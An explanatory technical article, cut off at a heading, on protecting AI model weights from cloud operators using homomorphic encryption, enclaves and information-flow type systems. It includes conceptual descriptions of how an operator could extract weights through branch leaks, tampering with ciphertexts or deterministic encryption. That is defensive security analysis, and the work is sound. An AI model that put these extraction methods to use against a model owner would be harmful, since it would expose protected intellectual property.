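# Keeping neural network weights secret on untrusted cloud hardware: what type systems and information-flow control can guarantee

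## Who must not learn the weights, and what the operator can see

A neural network is a program built around a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Inference means running the trained network on a new input. Many companies do this on rented machines in data centres, where whoever administers a machine can ordinarily read its whole memory, including the weights. Confidential inference aims to use a rented machine without giving the administrator that access. It draws on cryptography, which provides ways to compute on encrypted numbers, and on information flow, the study of what a program's visible behaviour reveals about its secret data. Hardware makers have since added processors that isolate part of their memory from the machine's operating system.

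### The computation and its secret

Most of the arithmetic in inference has one shape. A layer of the network takes a column of numbers x and computes

y = σ(Wx + b)

where W is a grid of weights (a matrix), b is a further column of weights, and σ is a simple function that acts on each entry by itself. A common choice of σ replaces every negative number with zero. With weights 2 and −1, b equal to zero and inputs 3 and 4, the product is 2·3 − 1·4 = 2, which σ leaves alone. With inputs 1 and 4 the product is −2, and σ turns it into 0. The result feeds the next layer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from a security firm and an AI developer, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion such numbers. The order and layout of the operations make up the model's architecture, and anyone who holds both the weights and the architecture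 can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, points out that weights embody large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, which a thief could exploit. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations used to make them. It contrasts weights with know-how, which is held in people's heads and messages. An owner can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but sending them to someone else's cloud gives up part of that advantage. Anthropic accordingly names weight security as one of its two main reasons for working on confidential inference.

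### Three parties, and a common confusion

The model owner trained the network and wants nobody else to have its weights. The user sends inputs and wants the inputs and answers kept private. The operator controls the machine that processes the inputs using the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that none of the three trusts the others. They add that an honest operator has its own reason to want this protection, since it would like to assure its customers that it cannot see their data.

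One party can hold two of these roles. When a developer serves its model from its own data centre, it is both owner and operator, so the weights need no protection from the operator. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a different arrangement, in which a developer delivers an encrypted model to a company that runs it on hardware it controls. The company is then both user and operator, so it chooses the inputs and also has the most access to the machine.

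"Encrypted inference" and "private inference" often refer to protecting the user's input rather than the model's weights. In the standard set-up for computing on hidden data, described by Mitchell, Sharma and colleagues in *Information-flow control for programming on encrypted data*, a client has a message m, a server has a function f, and the server must learn nothing about m. The obvious way to apply this to a neural network is to make m the user's input and f the network, including its weights, which the server holds in the clear. Such a system can be perfectly secure and still give the model owner no protection. To keep the weights secret, they have to be part of m, which leaves only the architecture in f. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the confidentiality of the data and of the model as independent goals, with different data paths and separate designs, and a system may meet either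 or both. *Computation on Encrypted Data using Dataflow Authentication* (Fischer, Fuhry and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of both, a medical network with encrypted weights that takes encrypted inputs and returns a result in 0.86 seconds.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on ciphertexts without the decryption key. Besides a procedure for making keys, a scheme has a procedure Enc that encrypts, a procedure Dec that decrypts with the secret key, and a procedure Eval that applies a function to encrypted data. With the keys left out of the notation, the scheme must satisfy

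Dec(Eval(f, Enc(m))) = f(m)

for every function f in the set it supports. Some schemes support only a restricted set, such as sums. A fully homomorphic scheme supports every function of polynomial complexity.

Let m be the pair of weights (2, −1) from the example above, and let f multiply them by the public inputs 3 and 4 and add the products. The owner sends Enc(m). The operator runs Eval and obtains a ciphertext that decrypts to 2, without having held either weight unencrypted. Only the owner has the key, so the owner, or hardware the owner trusts, must decrypt the answer before a user can read it.

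The equation guarantees only that the answer is correct. A scheme in which Enc and Dec leave the message unchanged would satisfy it. Cryptographers define secrecy separately, as a game in which an adversary picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, chosen at random, and has to say which it was. Fischer and colleagues make the usual requirement that no efficient adversary can win against their scheme with a probability noticeably different from one half.

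*BliMe*, a 2024 proposal for a new processor design by ElAtali, Gunn and colleagues, describes the fully homomorphic form of this encryption as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale of AI inference. Faster arithmetic would not solve a second problem, which is that the operator runs the program and can see which branch it takes. Mitchell and colleagues consider the statement "if x then y := 4 else y := 5" where x is encrypted. The server cannot tell which branch to take, so it must run both and compute x·4 + (1 − x)·5, which is 4 when x is 1 and 5 when x is 0. This works for a single choice but fails for a recursive function whose depth depends on a secret, because the set of possible paths may be infinite. Neural networks constantly make single choices of this kind, such as "if z is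 negative then 0 else z", where z is computed from the weights. Someone could decrypt the condition and tell the server which branch to take, but the operator would learn something about z each time.

### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), decrypts the weights, but only in memory that the operator's software cannot read. The hardware isolates a process or a whole virtual machine so that even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory, and it disables the debugging features that would otherwise expose a running program.

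Attestation gives the owner a reason to send the key, because the hardware signs a statement of which code it is running. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic lay out, the encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage. The enclave presents a signed document containing measurements (cryptographic hashes) of its code and a fresh public key. A key server sends back the key to the weights, encrypted under that public key, only if the signature is valid and the measurements match the expected ones.

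Attestation establishes that the enclave contains the expected code, but as ElAtali and colleagues stress, this code can have bugs that let an attacker reach the data. All the code in the enclave therefore belongs to the trusted code base, the software and hardware that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

### Explicit flow, implicit flow and noninterference

Suppose now that the encryption is sound and the enclave does what its maker claims. A program can still give the weights away by what it does with them. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, make the general point: encryption secures a channel between two endpoints, but it offers no assurance about what the receiving program does after decryption. To reason about that, one gives every variable a label, secret or public. Let w be a secret weight and p a public variable that the operator can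 read. An explicit flow copies the secret, perhaps by a detour:

```
t = w
p = t
```

An implicit flow leaks through the choice of branch:

```
p = 1
if w > 0 then p = 0
```

No line here copies w anywhere, yet the final value of p shows whether w is positive. When w is −3, for example, the second assignment never runs, so a monitor that checks for suspicious assignments finds none, but p = 1 still reveals that w is not positive. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that confidentiality is a property of the set of all the executions a program could have, not of any single execution. This program leaks only one bit, but Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives a similar program that copies the last bit of a secret, and a loop over the bits would copy the rest.

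Noninterference is the property that rules out both kinds of flow. Write P(M) for the memory that program P leaves behind when it starts from memory M. Then P satisfies noninterference if, whenever M1 and M2 agree on public locations, so do P(M1) and P(M2). Smith adds the proviso that both runs terminate. The implicit flow above fails the test: start once with w = 3 and once with w = −3, everything else equal, and p ends as 0 in one run and as 1 in the other. This program passes:

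```
w = w + p
p = 7
```

Public data may flow into secret data, and the final p is 7 whatever the weight was.

A useful network cannot literally satisfy noninterference, because its answers must depend on its weights. The program therefore has to release a value computed from secrets, and this deliberate release is called a declassification. If the program encrypts the answer for the user, the operator need not see it unencrypted, although an operator can usually open an account and query the network like any other customer.

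### A ladder of leakage models

Smith's definition covers only the final values of public variables, so it misses leaks through termination and timing. The program "while secret ≠ 0, do nothing" changes no variable, but it runs forever unless the secret is zero. Another example, which Smith adapts from earlier work, updates one of two arrays depending on a secret and then always updates the first. It takes the same number of steps either way, but on a server with a 16-kilobyte data cache it took twice as long when the secret was 0, because the two arrays kept pushing each other out of the cache.

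Sabelfeld and Myers state that a system protects information only with respect to a model of what attackers and users can see of its execution. A list of what the attacker can observe is called a leakage model, and a claim of confidentiality means little without one. Each model in the table adds to what the attacker can observe under the previous one, and is shown with a short program that was safe under the previous model but now leaks. In the programs, w is a secret weight, y, a and x are also secret, and only p is public.

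| The observer also sees | A program that now leaks w |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | p = w |
| Which branches the program takes | if w > 0 then y = a + a else y = a · a |
| Which memory addresses it touches | y = table[w] |
| Timing that depends on operands | y = x / w, on a processor where some divisions take longer |
| Power use, emissions, signals on the memory bus | y = x · w, even if every multiplication takes equally long |

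A program is data-oblivious if its branches, memory addresses and instruction timing do not depend on secrets. Such a program is safe in the first four rows if its outputs also reveal no secrets. ElAtali and colleagues explain that secrets may not decide a branch, serve as a jump target or memory address, or enter an instruction whose duration varies with its operands. These restrictions do not limit what can be computed in principle. To argue this, they use Konrad Zuse's Z3, a historical computer that has neither conditional branches nor indirect addressing but can simulate any Turing machine with a finite tape.

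Matrix multiplication is well suited to data-oblivious code. The number of loop iterations and the order of memory accesses depend on the size of the matrix, not on the numbers in it. Some optimizations break this property, such as skipping the multiplication whenever a weight is zero, which shows the operator where the zeros are. Even correct data-oblivious code reveals the matrix sizes. An operator who counts loop iterations can work out the dimensions of the layers, and so part of the architecture, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic want to keep secret along with the weights.

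The ladder still matters when the code runs in an enclave. Bertani's *Confidential Computing* compares the threat models of the main commercial technologies, from Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM, and all four place architectural side channels out of scope. (A side channel is any observable effect of execution, such as timing or cache use, that carries information about secrets.) If code inside such an enclave branches on a weight, the manufacturer does not promise to hide the branch.

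### Watching, tampering and touching the hardware

Operators also differ in what they can do, which the ladder does not describe. A passive attacker, called "honest but curious" in cryptography, runs the program as given and studies everything it can observe. Mitchell and colleagues develop their results for this case. An active attacker also interferes with the program. Fischer and colleagues assume one that can rewrite variables and program text outside the protected hardware, halt the program, step through it one instruction at a time and change its execution path.

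An active operator can learn much more than a passive one when a program reveals a branch decision about an encrypted value. Suppose x is an integer from 0 to 15 and the program tests whether x ≤ 7. A passive operator sees the outcome and learns one bit. An active operator who saw "yes" can add an encrypted 4 to x and run the test again, which shows whether x ≤ 3. By adding or subtracting further constants, the operator learns the exact value after four tests. The encryption doesn't prevent this, because homomorphic encryption is designed to allow addition on ciphertexts. If no decrypted value ever returns to the server, tampering can ruin the answer but does not expose the weights. A proof of noninterference is more vulnerable to tampering because it covers only one particular program and no longer applies if the operator runs another, which is why attestation matters to such proofs.

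The remaining distinction is between software and physical access. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public review draft, defines the operator to include both a malicious insider at the cloud provider and an outsider who has gained privileged access to its infrastructure. It lists another customer renting space on the same machine as a separate attacker. An outsider who breaks in over the network controls only the software, but an insider may also have physical access to the machine. ElAtali and colleagues assume the attacker controls all the software on the server, including the operating system, but they exclude attacks that require physical access, such as measuring the power supply.

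According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), the threat model of the confidential virtual machines that cloud providers sell covers neither physical attacks nor side channels, so customers still have to trust the provider, and attestation does not tell them which operator hosts the machine. The model owner wants to keep the weights from a hostile administrator. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), grants that the technology makes attacks harder but considers it not secure enough against targeted, active attacks by such an administrator.

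The problem is most serious when the hardware sits on a customer's own premises, an arrangement NVIDIA proposes and in which it says the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights. The customer can work on the machine in private for as long as it likes, so a guarantee that covers only software attacks leaves out much of what this operator could do. RAND's two highest security levels for weights, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, accordingly call for enclaves that also protect against physical attack.

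## Type systems for programs that mix encrypted and public values

Noninterference is a property of all of a program's possible runs, so testing a few of them cannot establish it. A type system can establish it by checking the program's text. It assigns each expression a type according to fixed rules and rejects programs that break them, much as an ordinary compiler refuses to add a number to a piece of text. The designer proves once that every program that follows the rules satisfies noninterference.

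In 2012 Mitchell and colleagues published a small functional language for programs that mix encrypted and public values. A client supplies secret inputs, and one or more servers compute on them in encrypted form. Before the program runs, a type checker decides whether the servers can execute it without learning the secrets. To protect weights, the model owner acts as the client and supplies the weights as the secret inputs. The language developed from one that Bain, Mitchell and colleagues described in *A Domain-Specific Language for Computing on Encrypted Data*. The earlier language's formal core had no conditionals, recursion or mutable memory. Each of these adds behavior that a server can observe, and most of the new rules deal with them.

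### Labels for values and for places in the program

Every value's type has a label, P for public or S for secret, with P ranked below S (written P ⊑ S). A program may use a public value where it expects a secret one, but not the reverse. The result of combining two values takes the higher of their labels, so multiplying a secret weight by a public input gives a secret result (written P ⊔ S = S).

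These labels stop explicit flows. To stop implicit flows, the checker also gives each point in the program a context label, C. C is S inside the branches of a conditional that tests a secret, and P at points the program reaches whatever the secrets are. The main rules are as follows.

| Expression | Conditions for accepting it in context C |
|---|---|
| if e then e1 else e2 | e1 and e2 must both pass in context C ⊔ L, where L is the label of e; the result's label is at least L |
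| r := e | the contents of memory cell r must have a label at least as high as C, as the label of e, and as the label on the choice of cell |
| reveal e | C must be P |
| f(e), where f is recursive | C must be P, and the choice of f must be public |

The operation "reveal" decrypts a value and makes it public. It is the language's form of declassification.

The context label is a standard device in information-flow research. *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (2026) uses one to divide a program between an enclave and ordinary memory. It lets a program change a secret bank balance inside a branch that depends on a secret, as long as any public action, such as printing a message, waits until the branches have rejoined. Mitchell and colleagues need a stricter rule because their server can observe every step, so they treat any difference in control flow as a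 public effect. They also require that whether a computation ends not depend on a secret. Older systems such as Jif, an extension of Java, allow that leak.

A server that holds only ciphertexts cannot run most leaky programs, because it cannot see the values they branch on. Mitchell and colleagues therefore describe their type system as ruling out code that the servers could not implement. On ordinary hardware, leaky programs do run, so a checker has to reject them to prevent the leak.

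### One neuron through the rules

Mitchell and colleagues take email filtering as their example, but a single neuron is enough to try out the rules. Let its secret weights be 3 and −2 and its secret bias (the number added at the end) be 1, and let the inputs x1 and x2 be public. The neuron first computes

z = 3·x1 − 2·x2 + 1

and then replaces z with zero if it is negative, an operation known as ReLU (short for rectified linear unit). With input (4, 5), z is 12 − 10 + 1 = 3 and the answer is 3. With input (4, 7), z is 12 − 14 + 1 = −1 and the answer is 0.

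Since the weights carry the label S, so does z, and so does the outcome of the test z > 0. Suppose a programmer writes the answer to a public memory cell called out:

```
if z > 0 then out := z else out := 0
```

The checker finds two faults here. The assignment out := z copies a secret into a public cell. The assignment out := 0 copies no secret, but it is in a branch of a secret test, where C is S, so the assignment rule requires a secret cell. Replacing out := z with out := 1 would remove the first fault but not the second, because out would still show whether z was positive.

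If the programmer gives the contents of `out` the label S, the same line type-checks. The server has only an encrypted bit b, equal to 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise, so it evaluates both branches and combines the first result, x, with the second, y, as b·x + (1 − b)·y. For ReLU, x is z and y is 0.

| Input | z | b | b·z + (1 − b)·0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (4, 7) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The server performs the same operations and produces a ciphertext whether or not the input activates the neuron, so nothing observable on the server reveals which case occurred.

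### What running both branches requires

Running a branch that the program should have skipped is normally unsafe, because the branch might print something, overwrite memory or never finish. The rules prevent these problems. Mitchell and colleagues prove that code that passes the checker in a secret context always terminates, reveals nothing and has no publicly observable effect on memory, a lemma they call conditional purity. The merge then discards the unwanted branch's results.

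The restriction on "reveal" is easiest to understand in this light. Consider the expression

```
if z > 0 then (reveal w1) else 17
```

where w1 is the first weight. A server that runs both branches would obtain w1 even when z is negative. If it somehow ran only the correct branch, the presence or absence of a decryption would show the sign of z. The checker rejects the expression because the reveal stands in a secret context.

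The server must also merge memory. Suppose a program keeps a secret count of how often the neuron fires and adds 1 to it only if z > 0. The server runs each branch from the same starting memory, which gives it two versions of the count, and stores b·(count + 1) + (1 − b)·count. It does the same for every cell that the branches may have changed.

A secret can also determine which cell the program writes to, as in

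```
(if s then r1 else r2) := 42
```

If r1 and r2 hold public values, an observer could learn s by checking which one now contains 42, so the checker rejects the line. If they hold secret values, the checker accepts the line, and the server updates both cells, merging the old and new contents of each. This prevents leaks through memory addresses as well as branches.

The formula b·x + (1 − b)·y works only when x and y are numbers or similar simple values. When the branches return functions, the server stores both functions and the encrypted bit in what Mitchell and colleagues call a deferred decision. When an argument arrives, the server applies both functions and merges the results. A model owner could use this to hide a small part of the architecture, such as whether a layer applies ReLU or leaves its values unchanged, but the server would have to compute both versions.

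The prototype was slow. Mitchell and colleagues timed batches of 1,000 operations in one set-up where five servers held pieces of each secret number. Multiplying secret numbers took 1.71 seconds per batch and comparing them took 406.8 seconds, against a few milliseconds for public numbers. When the neuron's inputs are public, the weighted sum takes almost no time, since each server can multiply its piece by a known number without communicating with the others. The single test z > 0 takes about 0.4 seconds. Checking an email address against a secret list of 100 took 2.4 minutes.

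Much of that came from a simple protocol that needed a round of messages for every multiplication, and Mitchell and colleagues expected better protocols to help. *EzPC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) later presented a compiler for secure two-party machine learning that combines a technique based on arithmetic with one based on Boolean circuits. This suits a neuron, which computes a weighted sum using arithmetic and then makes a comparison that is easier to express in bits.

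### Loops that stop on a secret

ReLU needs one test per neuron, which the merge handles. A loop whose length depends on a secret is a different matter. Take a function that counts z down to zero:

```
countdown(z) = if z ≤ 0 then 0 else countdown(z − 1)
```

On ordinary hardware, countdown calls itself three times for input (4, 5), where z is 3, and not at all for input (4, 7). An operator who counts the calls learns the exact value of z whenever z is positive. A server computing on ciphertexts would never finish, because it must run both branches on every call, and one of them calls countdown again.

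The rules reject the function because the inner call is in a branch of a secret test, where C is S, and a recursive function can be called only where C is P. Countdown always terminates when it runs unencrypted, but the checker cautiously treats every recursive function as one that might run forever, without trying to prove that individual functions terminate.

Recursion is still allowed if it depends only on public data. Mitchell and colleagues compare two encrypted email fingerprints bit by bit with a recursive function that stops after 160 bits. The server can stop at the right point because the position is public, even though the bits are secret. A recursive function can add up the products for a neuron with thousands of inputs in the same way, because the number of inputs is public.

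When the stopping point really is secret, a programmer can set a public limit and always run that many passes:

```
repeat 10 times: if z > 0 then z := z − 1 else z := z
```

The secret test now determines only whether a pass has any effect. The loop gives the same result as countdown for every whole number z from 0 to 10, but it always runs ten passes, even when z starts at 0. *RV2GC* (2026) applies the same method to machine instructions. It is a processor design for garbled circuits, a technique in which one party scrambles a circuit so that another can evaluate it without seeing the values. A public schedule fixes which instructions run, and protected conditions determine which results take effect.

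### The two theorems

Mitchell and colleagues prove two theorems about programs that pass the checker. They define a reference run, which executes the program without encryption, and a distributed run, which the servers carry out. Each run produces a list of observations, O, containing every value the program revealed, in order.

The correctness theorem guarantees that if a well-typed program's reference run ends with a simple value y and observations O, the distributed run on the same inputs ends with the same y, possibly encrypted, and the same O. Running both branches and merging them therefore never changes the answer.

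The security theorem compares two distributed runs of one program on different secret inputs. If both runs yield the same observations, what the untrusted servers see in one run is indistinguishable from what they see in the other. The servers therefore learn nothing about the secrets beyond what the revealed values imply.

That condition matters when the neuron's program reveals its answer. On input (4, 5), weights (1, −1) with bias 4 also give 4 − 5 + 4 = 3, so the server cannot tell whether the owner loaded these weights or the original ones. On input (4, 7), the alternative weights give 1 and the original ones give 0, so the theorem does not prevent the server from telling them apart. An operator who collects enough answers can work out the neuron's weights. The theorem excludes other leaks, but it does not limit how much the answers disclose.

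Nor does the checker stop a programmer from revealing more than the answer. This version of ReLU passes:

```
if (reveal (z > 0)) then z else 0
```

After the reveal the test is public, so the server runs one branch instead of two. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a choice between speed and complete secrecy. The theorem still holds because the revealed bit counts as an observation. But a network that computed every ReLU this way would reveal to the operator the sign of z at every neuron for every input. A well-typed program is safe only if its reveals are safe, which someone has to judge separately.

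Both theorems also rest on assumptions about the servers and the encryption. The encryption must satisfy a list of conditions that Mitchell and colleagues call a secure execution platform. Fully homomorphic encryption on one server meets these conditions and is secure against attackers with limited computing power. Secret sharing also meets them. The client splits each secret into pieces for N servers, and any group of fewer than k servers learns nothing, however much computing power it has. Only fully homomorphic encryption is useful for weights on a single untrusted cloud, because an operator who runs all N servers holds all the pieces.

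The attacker must also be passive. Mitchell and colleagues mention established methods for detecting a server that deviates from the program, such as zero-knowledge proofs, but do not include them in their system. The same assumption appears in newer work, including *Towards a DSL for hybrid secure computation* (2025), which combines homomorphic encryption with enclaves.

The model omits timing, and Mitchell and colleagues consider timing attacks irrelevant because the servers can observe only their own execution. This is reasonable for homomorphic encryption, because the server's running time depends on ciphertexts and public data. If that time helped the server distinguish two sets of weights, the server could break the encryption by timing its own computation. The argument does not cover the time the key holder takes to decrypt a revealed value. It also fails if the same program runs inside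 an enclave, where the processor works on the unencrypted weights and its timing can depend on them.

The proofs also do not cover all of the implementation, which supports arrays of public length and loops with a fixed bound. Neural networks need both, but the formal language omits them to keep the proofs manageable.

### Noninterference for ciphertexts

Suppose a program encrypts a weight and stores the ciphertext in a public cell p. The final value of p is different when the weight is 3 than when it is −2, so the program violates noninterference in its original form. Yet an observer without the key learns nothing useful from the difference.

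Cryptography provides a weaker requirement that fits this case. Consider an attacker A who inspects the public memory after a run and answers 0 or 1. Its advantage in telling two sets of weights W1 and W2 apart is

Adv(A) = |Pr[A answers 1 after a run with W1] − Pr[A answers 1 after a run with W2]|

A program satisfies computational noninterference if, for any two sets of secrets, every efficient attacker has only a negligible advantage in telling which set the program used. The definition compares probabilities because encryption is usually randomized, so two runs with identical weights can produce different ciphertexts.

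Courant, Ene and Lakhnech show in *Computationally sound typing for Non-Interference* that a type checker can soundly give every ciphertext the label P only for some kinds of encryption. Probabilistic encryption mixes in fresh random numbers each time, so encrypting the same weight twice almost always gives two different ciphertexts. Deterministic encryption always turns the same message into the same ciphertext under a given key. Block ciphers such as AES are deterministic when a program applies them directly to each block of data.

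If a program encrypts two secret weights directly with a block cipher and publishes the results, an observer can see whether the weights are equal. This leak is small for two weights but grows with the number of weights in the network. If each weight is an 8-bit number encrypted separately, there are at most 256 different ciphertexts. An operator could count how often each occurs and, if zero is the most common weight, find every zero in the network. Some processors' memory encryption repeats ciphertexts in a similar way.

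Courant and colleagues also give a program that uses such comparisons to copy the entire secret. For each bit position, it encrypts the secret h twice, once unchanged and once with that bit set to 1. The ciphertexts match only if the bit was already 1. For example, if h is 101 in binary, setting the first or last bit to 1 changes nothing, so the ciphertexts match. Setting the middle bit to 1 gives 111, so they differ. The program thus recovers 101 using only variables that the naive rule would label public.

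Adding a fresh random number to h before each encryption repairs the program. Addition here is bitwise exclusive-or, which flips the bits of h wherever the random number has a 1. Drawing one random number per bit position and using it in both encryptions does not help, because the two sums are then equal exactly when the original messages were. The type system therefore tracks randomness as well as secrecy. It lets a program publish an encryption only if the message contains a random value that the program has not used for another encryption. Publishing the encryption of a public value can also leak a secret. If a program has already published the encryption of h + r, publishing the encryption of r would show whether h is zero.

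A program need not draw a new random number for every block, though. The output of a good block cipher itself looks random, so it can serve as the random value for the next block. With l0 random and h1 and h2 secret, the checker accepts

```
l1 := Enc(k, l0 + h1)
l2 := Enc(k, l1 + h2)
```

This is cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long files, and an owner could use it to encrypt weights for storage.

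Courant and colleagues also calculate how strong the guarantee is. They assume that no attacker with a given amount of time can distinguish the cipher from a randomly chosen permutation of blocks with an advantage greater than ε′. If two starting memories look identical to the public observer, and a well-typed program then makes at most T encryptions of blocks that can take |U| values, the attacker's advantage is at most

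2ε′ + 2T²/|U|

The second term bounds the effect of coincidences, such as two encryptions receiving the same input. A trillion two-byte weights fill 1.25·10¹¹ blocks of AES, which has 128-bit blocks, and the term is about 10⁻¹⁶. The older cipher DES has 64-bit blocks, so the same weights fill twice as many blocks and the term is several thousand. Since no advantage can exceed 1, the theorem gives no guarantee for DES with this many weights.

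The theorem covers a narrower situation than inference on a rented machine. The language of Courant and colleagues has no decryption, and the observer sees only the final values of public variables. A program may therefore branch on a secret as long as both branches change only secret variables. This would be unsafe if the machine's operator could see which branch runs.

### Typed homomorphic encryption and active attackers

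An active operator can change ciphertexts as well as read them. *Information-Flow Types for Homomorphic Encryptions* (Fournet, Planul and Rezk, 2011) presents a type system for this harder case. The system covers several kinds of encryption and is illustrated with ElGamal and Paillier, two schemes that support only one basic operation on hidden values. Multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies the hidden numbers in ElGamal and adds them in Paillier, so raising a Paillier ciphertext to the fourth power multiplies the hidden number by 4.

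Paillier is enough for the weighted sum in the neuron, provided that the inputs are public. For input (4, 5) the server computes

Enc(3)⁴ · Enc(−2)⁵ · Enc(1) = Enc(12 − 10 + 1) = Enc(3)

where the equals signs mean that both sides decrypt to the same number. ReLU is out of reach, because Paillier provides neither a comparison nor a way to multiply two encrypted numbers, and the merge b·z requires both. Mitchell and colleagues allow for such schemes in their own language, but only by restricting its conditionals further.

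The rules of Fournet and colleagues govern four operations: encrypting, computing on ciphertexts, decrypting, and blinding. Blinding changes the random part of a ciphertext without changing the number it encrypts. Suppose the owner's machine publishes one of two ciphertexts that the operator already has, and a secret determines which one. Each ciphertext still hides its contents, but the operator can learn the secret by comparing the published one with the two originals. Blinding the chosen ciphertext before publishing it prevents this comparison. In the Paillier scheme, this means multiplying it by a fresh encryption of zero.

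Fournet and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every well-typed program in their system satisfies computational noninterference against active attackers. The result covers integrity as well as confidentiality, so an attacker also cannot influence data marked as trustworthy.

The difference between passive and active attackers matters a great deal for protecting weights. Suppose the operator returns encrypted answers, which the owner decrypts and publishes. An active operator can return Enc(3), the ciphertext of the first weight, in place of an answer, and the owner will publish the weight. Homomorphic encryption does not reveal the substitution to the owner, because answers are normally encrypted under the same key as the weights. The security theorem of Mitchell and colleagues does not cover this attack, because it assumes that servers follow the program. Releasing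 branch results to an active attacker is dangerous for a similar reason.

The noninterference theorem of Fournet and colleagues implies that a program that publishes such a decryption cannot be well-typed. But this strict form of noninterference also rules out publishing a correctly computed answer, because that depends on the weights too. The answer has to stay encrypted, or the owner must make an exception that the theorem does not cover. Mitchell and colleagues build in such an exception with "reveal", but only for passive attackers.

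### What changes when the secrets are weights

None of the papers on these type systems uses a neural network as its example. Mitchell and colleagues check a list of trusted email senders, and Bain and colleagues find the richest of several millionaires without disclosing their fortunes. Courant and colleagues type-check a short piece of block-cipher code. Fournet and colleagues apply their system to private search on data streams and to part of Craig Gentry's construction of fully homomorphic encryption. Chandran and colleagues do address machine learning, but for two parties who compute together, so a model owner would have to take part in every inference instead of handing the work to a cloud.

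Networks nevertheless suit the rules better than most programs do. Ali, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe *HEIR*, a compiler for homomorphic encryption. They report that all the specialised compilers in their field target neural networks, and they attribute the compilers' success partly to the networks' lack of control flow. In HEIR, a programmer marks values as secret, and an analysis determines which operations combine two ciphertexts and which combine a ciphertext with an ordinary number. With secret weights and public inputs, every multiplication in the neuron's weighted sum is between a ciphertext and an ordinary number, while the merge for ReLU multiplies two ciphertexts, b and z. If the user also encrypts the inputs, the multiplications in the sum are between ciphertexts too.

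The labels protect the values of the weights but not how many there are. *Towards a DSL for hybrid secure computation* states that it leaves the size of a vector unprotected, as a compromise between security and usability. Padding every vector to a maximum size would hide it, but would require more memory and longer messages. For the neuron, padding adds inputs with weight zero, which leaves the answer unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues note that their system could in principle hide a whole algorithm by treating its code as secret data for an interpreter. Doing this for a network would hide its architecture too, but would add the interpreter's work on encrypted data to every step.

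The rules also reject the loop that a language model uses to generate an answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces a special end marker. It computes each token from the secret weights, so the test for the marker is secret. The program must either reveal the result after each token, which lets the operator learn the answer's length, or always run to a public limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the server computes 1,000 tokens even if the answer ends after 40.

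## Running a whole network without secret branches under homomorphic encryption

In several steps of ordinary inference code, including the loop that generates text, values computed from the weights determine what the machine does next. Each of these steps has a branch-free form, in which the machine performs the same operations whatever the weights are. The extra work ranges from none to many times the original amount.

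| Step | What the weights decide in ordinary code | Branch-free form | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | nothing | unchanged | none |
| ReLU | which of two results to keep | compute both, then select | one selection per neuron |
| Max-pooling over four values | which value survives | three selections in a row | the selections |
| Softmax | which score is largest | subtract a fixed public bound | extra rounds to cover a wider range |
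| Skipping zero weights | which multiplications to run | multiply by the zeros too | tenfold if 90% of weights are zero |
| Early exit | after which layer to stop | run every layer, then select | fourfold if the network would stop after 8 of 32 layers |
| Expert routing | which sub-networks to run | run all of them | sixteenfold for 8 of 128 experts |
| End of the text | how many tokens to compute | run to a public limit | every token after the real end |

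### Products, maxima and softmax

Matrix products already follow a fixed schedule. ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues (2024) rely on this in *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions*, which presents a secured version of Gemmini, a matrix-multiplication hardware design that takes a constant number of cycles to produce each row of results. They also point out that accelerators compute ReLU in fixed logic that takes the same time for every input, whereas software often branches.

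Max-pooling, common in image networks, keeps the largest value in a small group. It can be computed with ReLU, because max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). Finding the largest of four values takes three such steps, the same as the number of comparisons in ordinary code.

Softmax takes more thought. It turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and language models use it in attention, the step that decides how much each earlier token contributes to the current one:

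softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

Exponentials overflow quickly, so ordinary code finds the largest score and subtracts it from all of them, which leaves the result unchanged. Finding a maximum under encryption is expensive. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, subtract a constant instead, which they estimate beforehand by running the unencrypted model on sample text. They then shrink the scores by a factor of 2ᵏ so that the exponentials stay manageable, and undo the shrinking in k rounds with the identity

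softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

For example, if the softmax of two scores is (2/3, 1/3), the squares are 4/9 and 1/9, and dividing them by their sum, 5/9, gives the softmax of the doubled scores, (4/5, 1/5). None of the steps requires a comparison. A constant that is too low pushes some scores outside the range the method can handle, and one that is too high adds rounds.

Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public, so they can publish these constants. When the weights are secret, the constants and the number of rounds reveal information about them. The owner must either accept that disclosure or choose values loose enough to work for any model of the same shape.

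Zero-skipping and early exit exist only to save computation, and the branch-free form cancels the saving. An owner could restore the speed of zero-skipping by publishing the positions of the zeros and keeping only the other weights secret, but this discloses part of what training produced. Early exit has no comparable compromise. It computes a confidence score at intermediate layers and stops once the score is high enough, so a machine that has to run all 32 layers anyway gains nothing from it.

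### Mixture-of-experts routing

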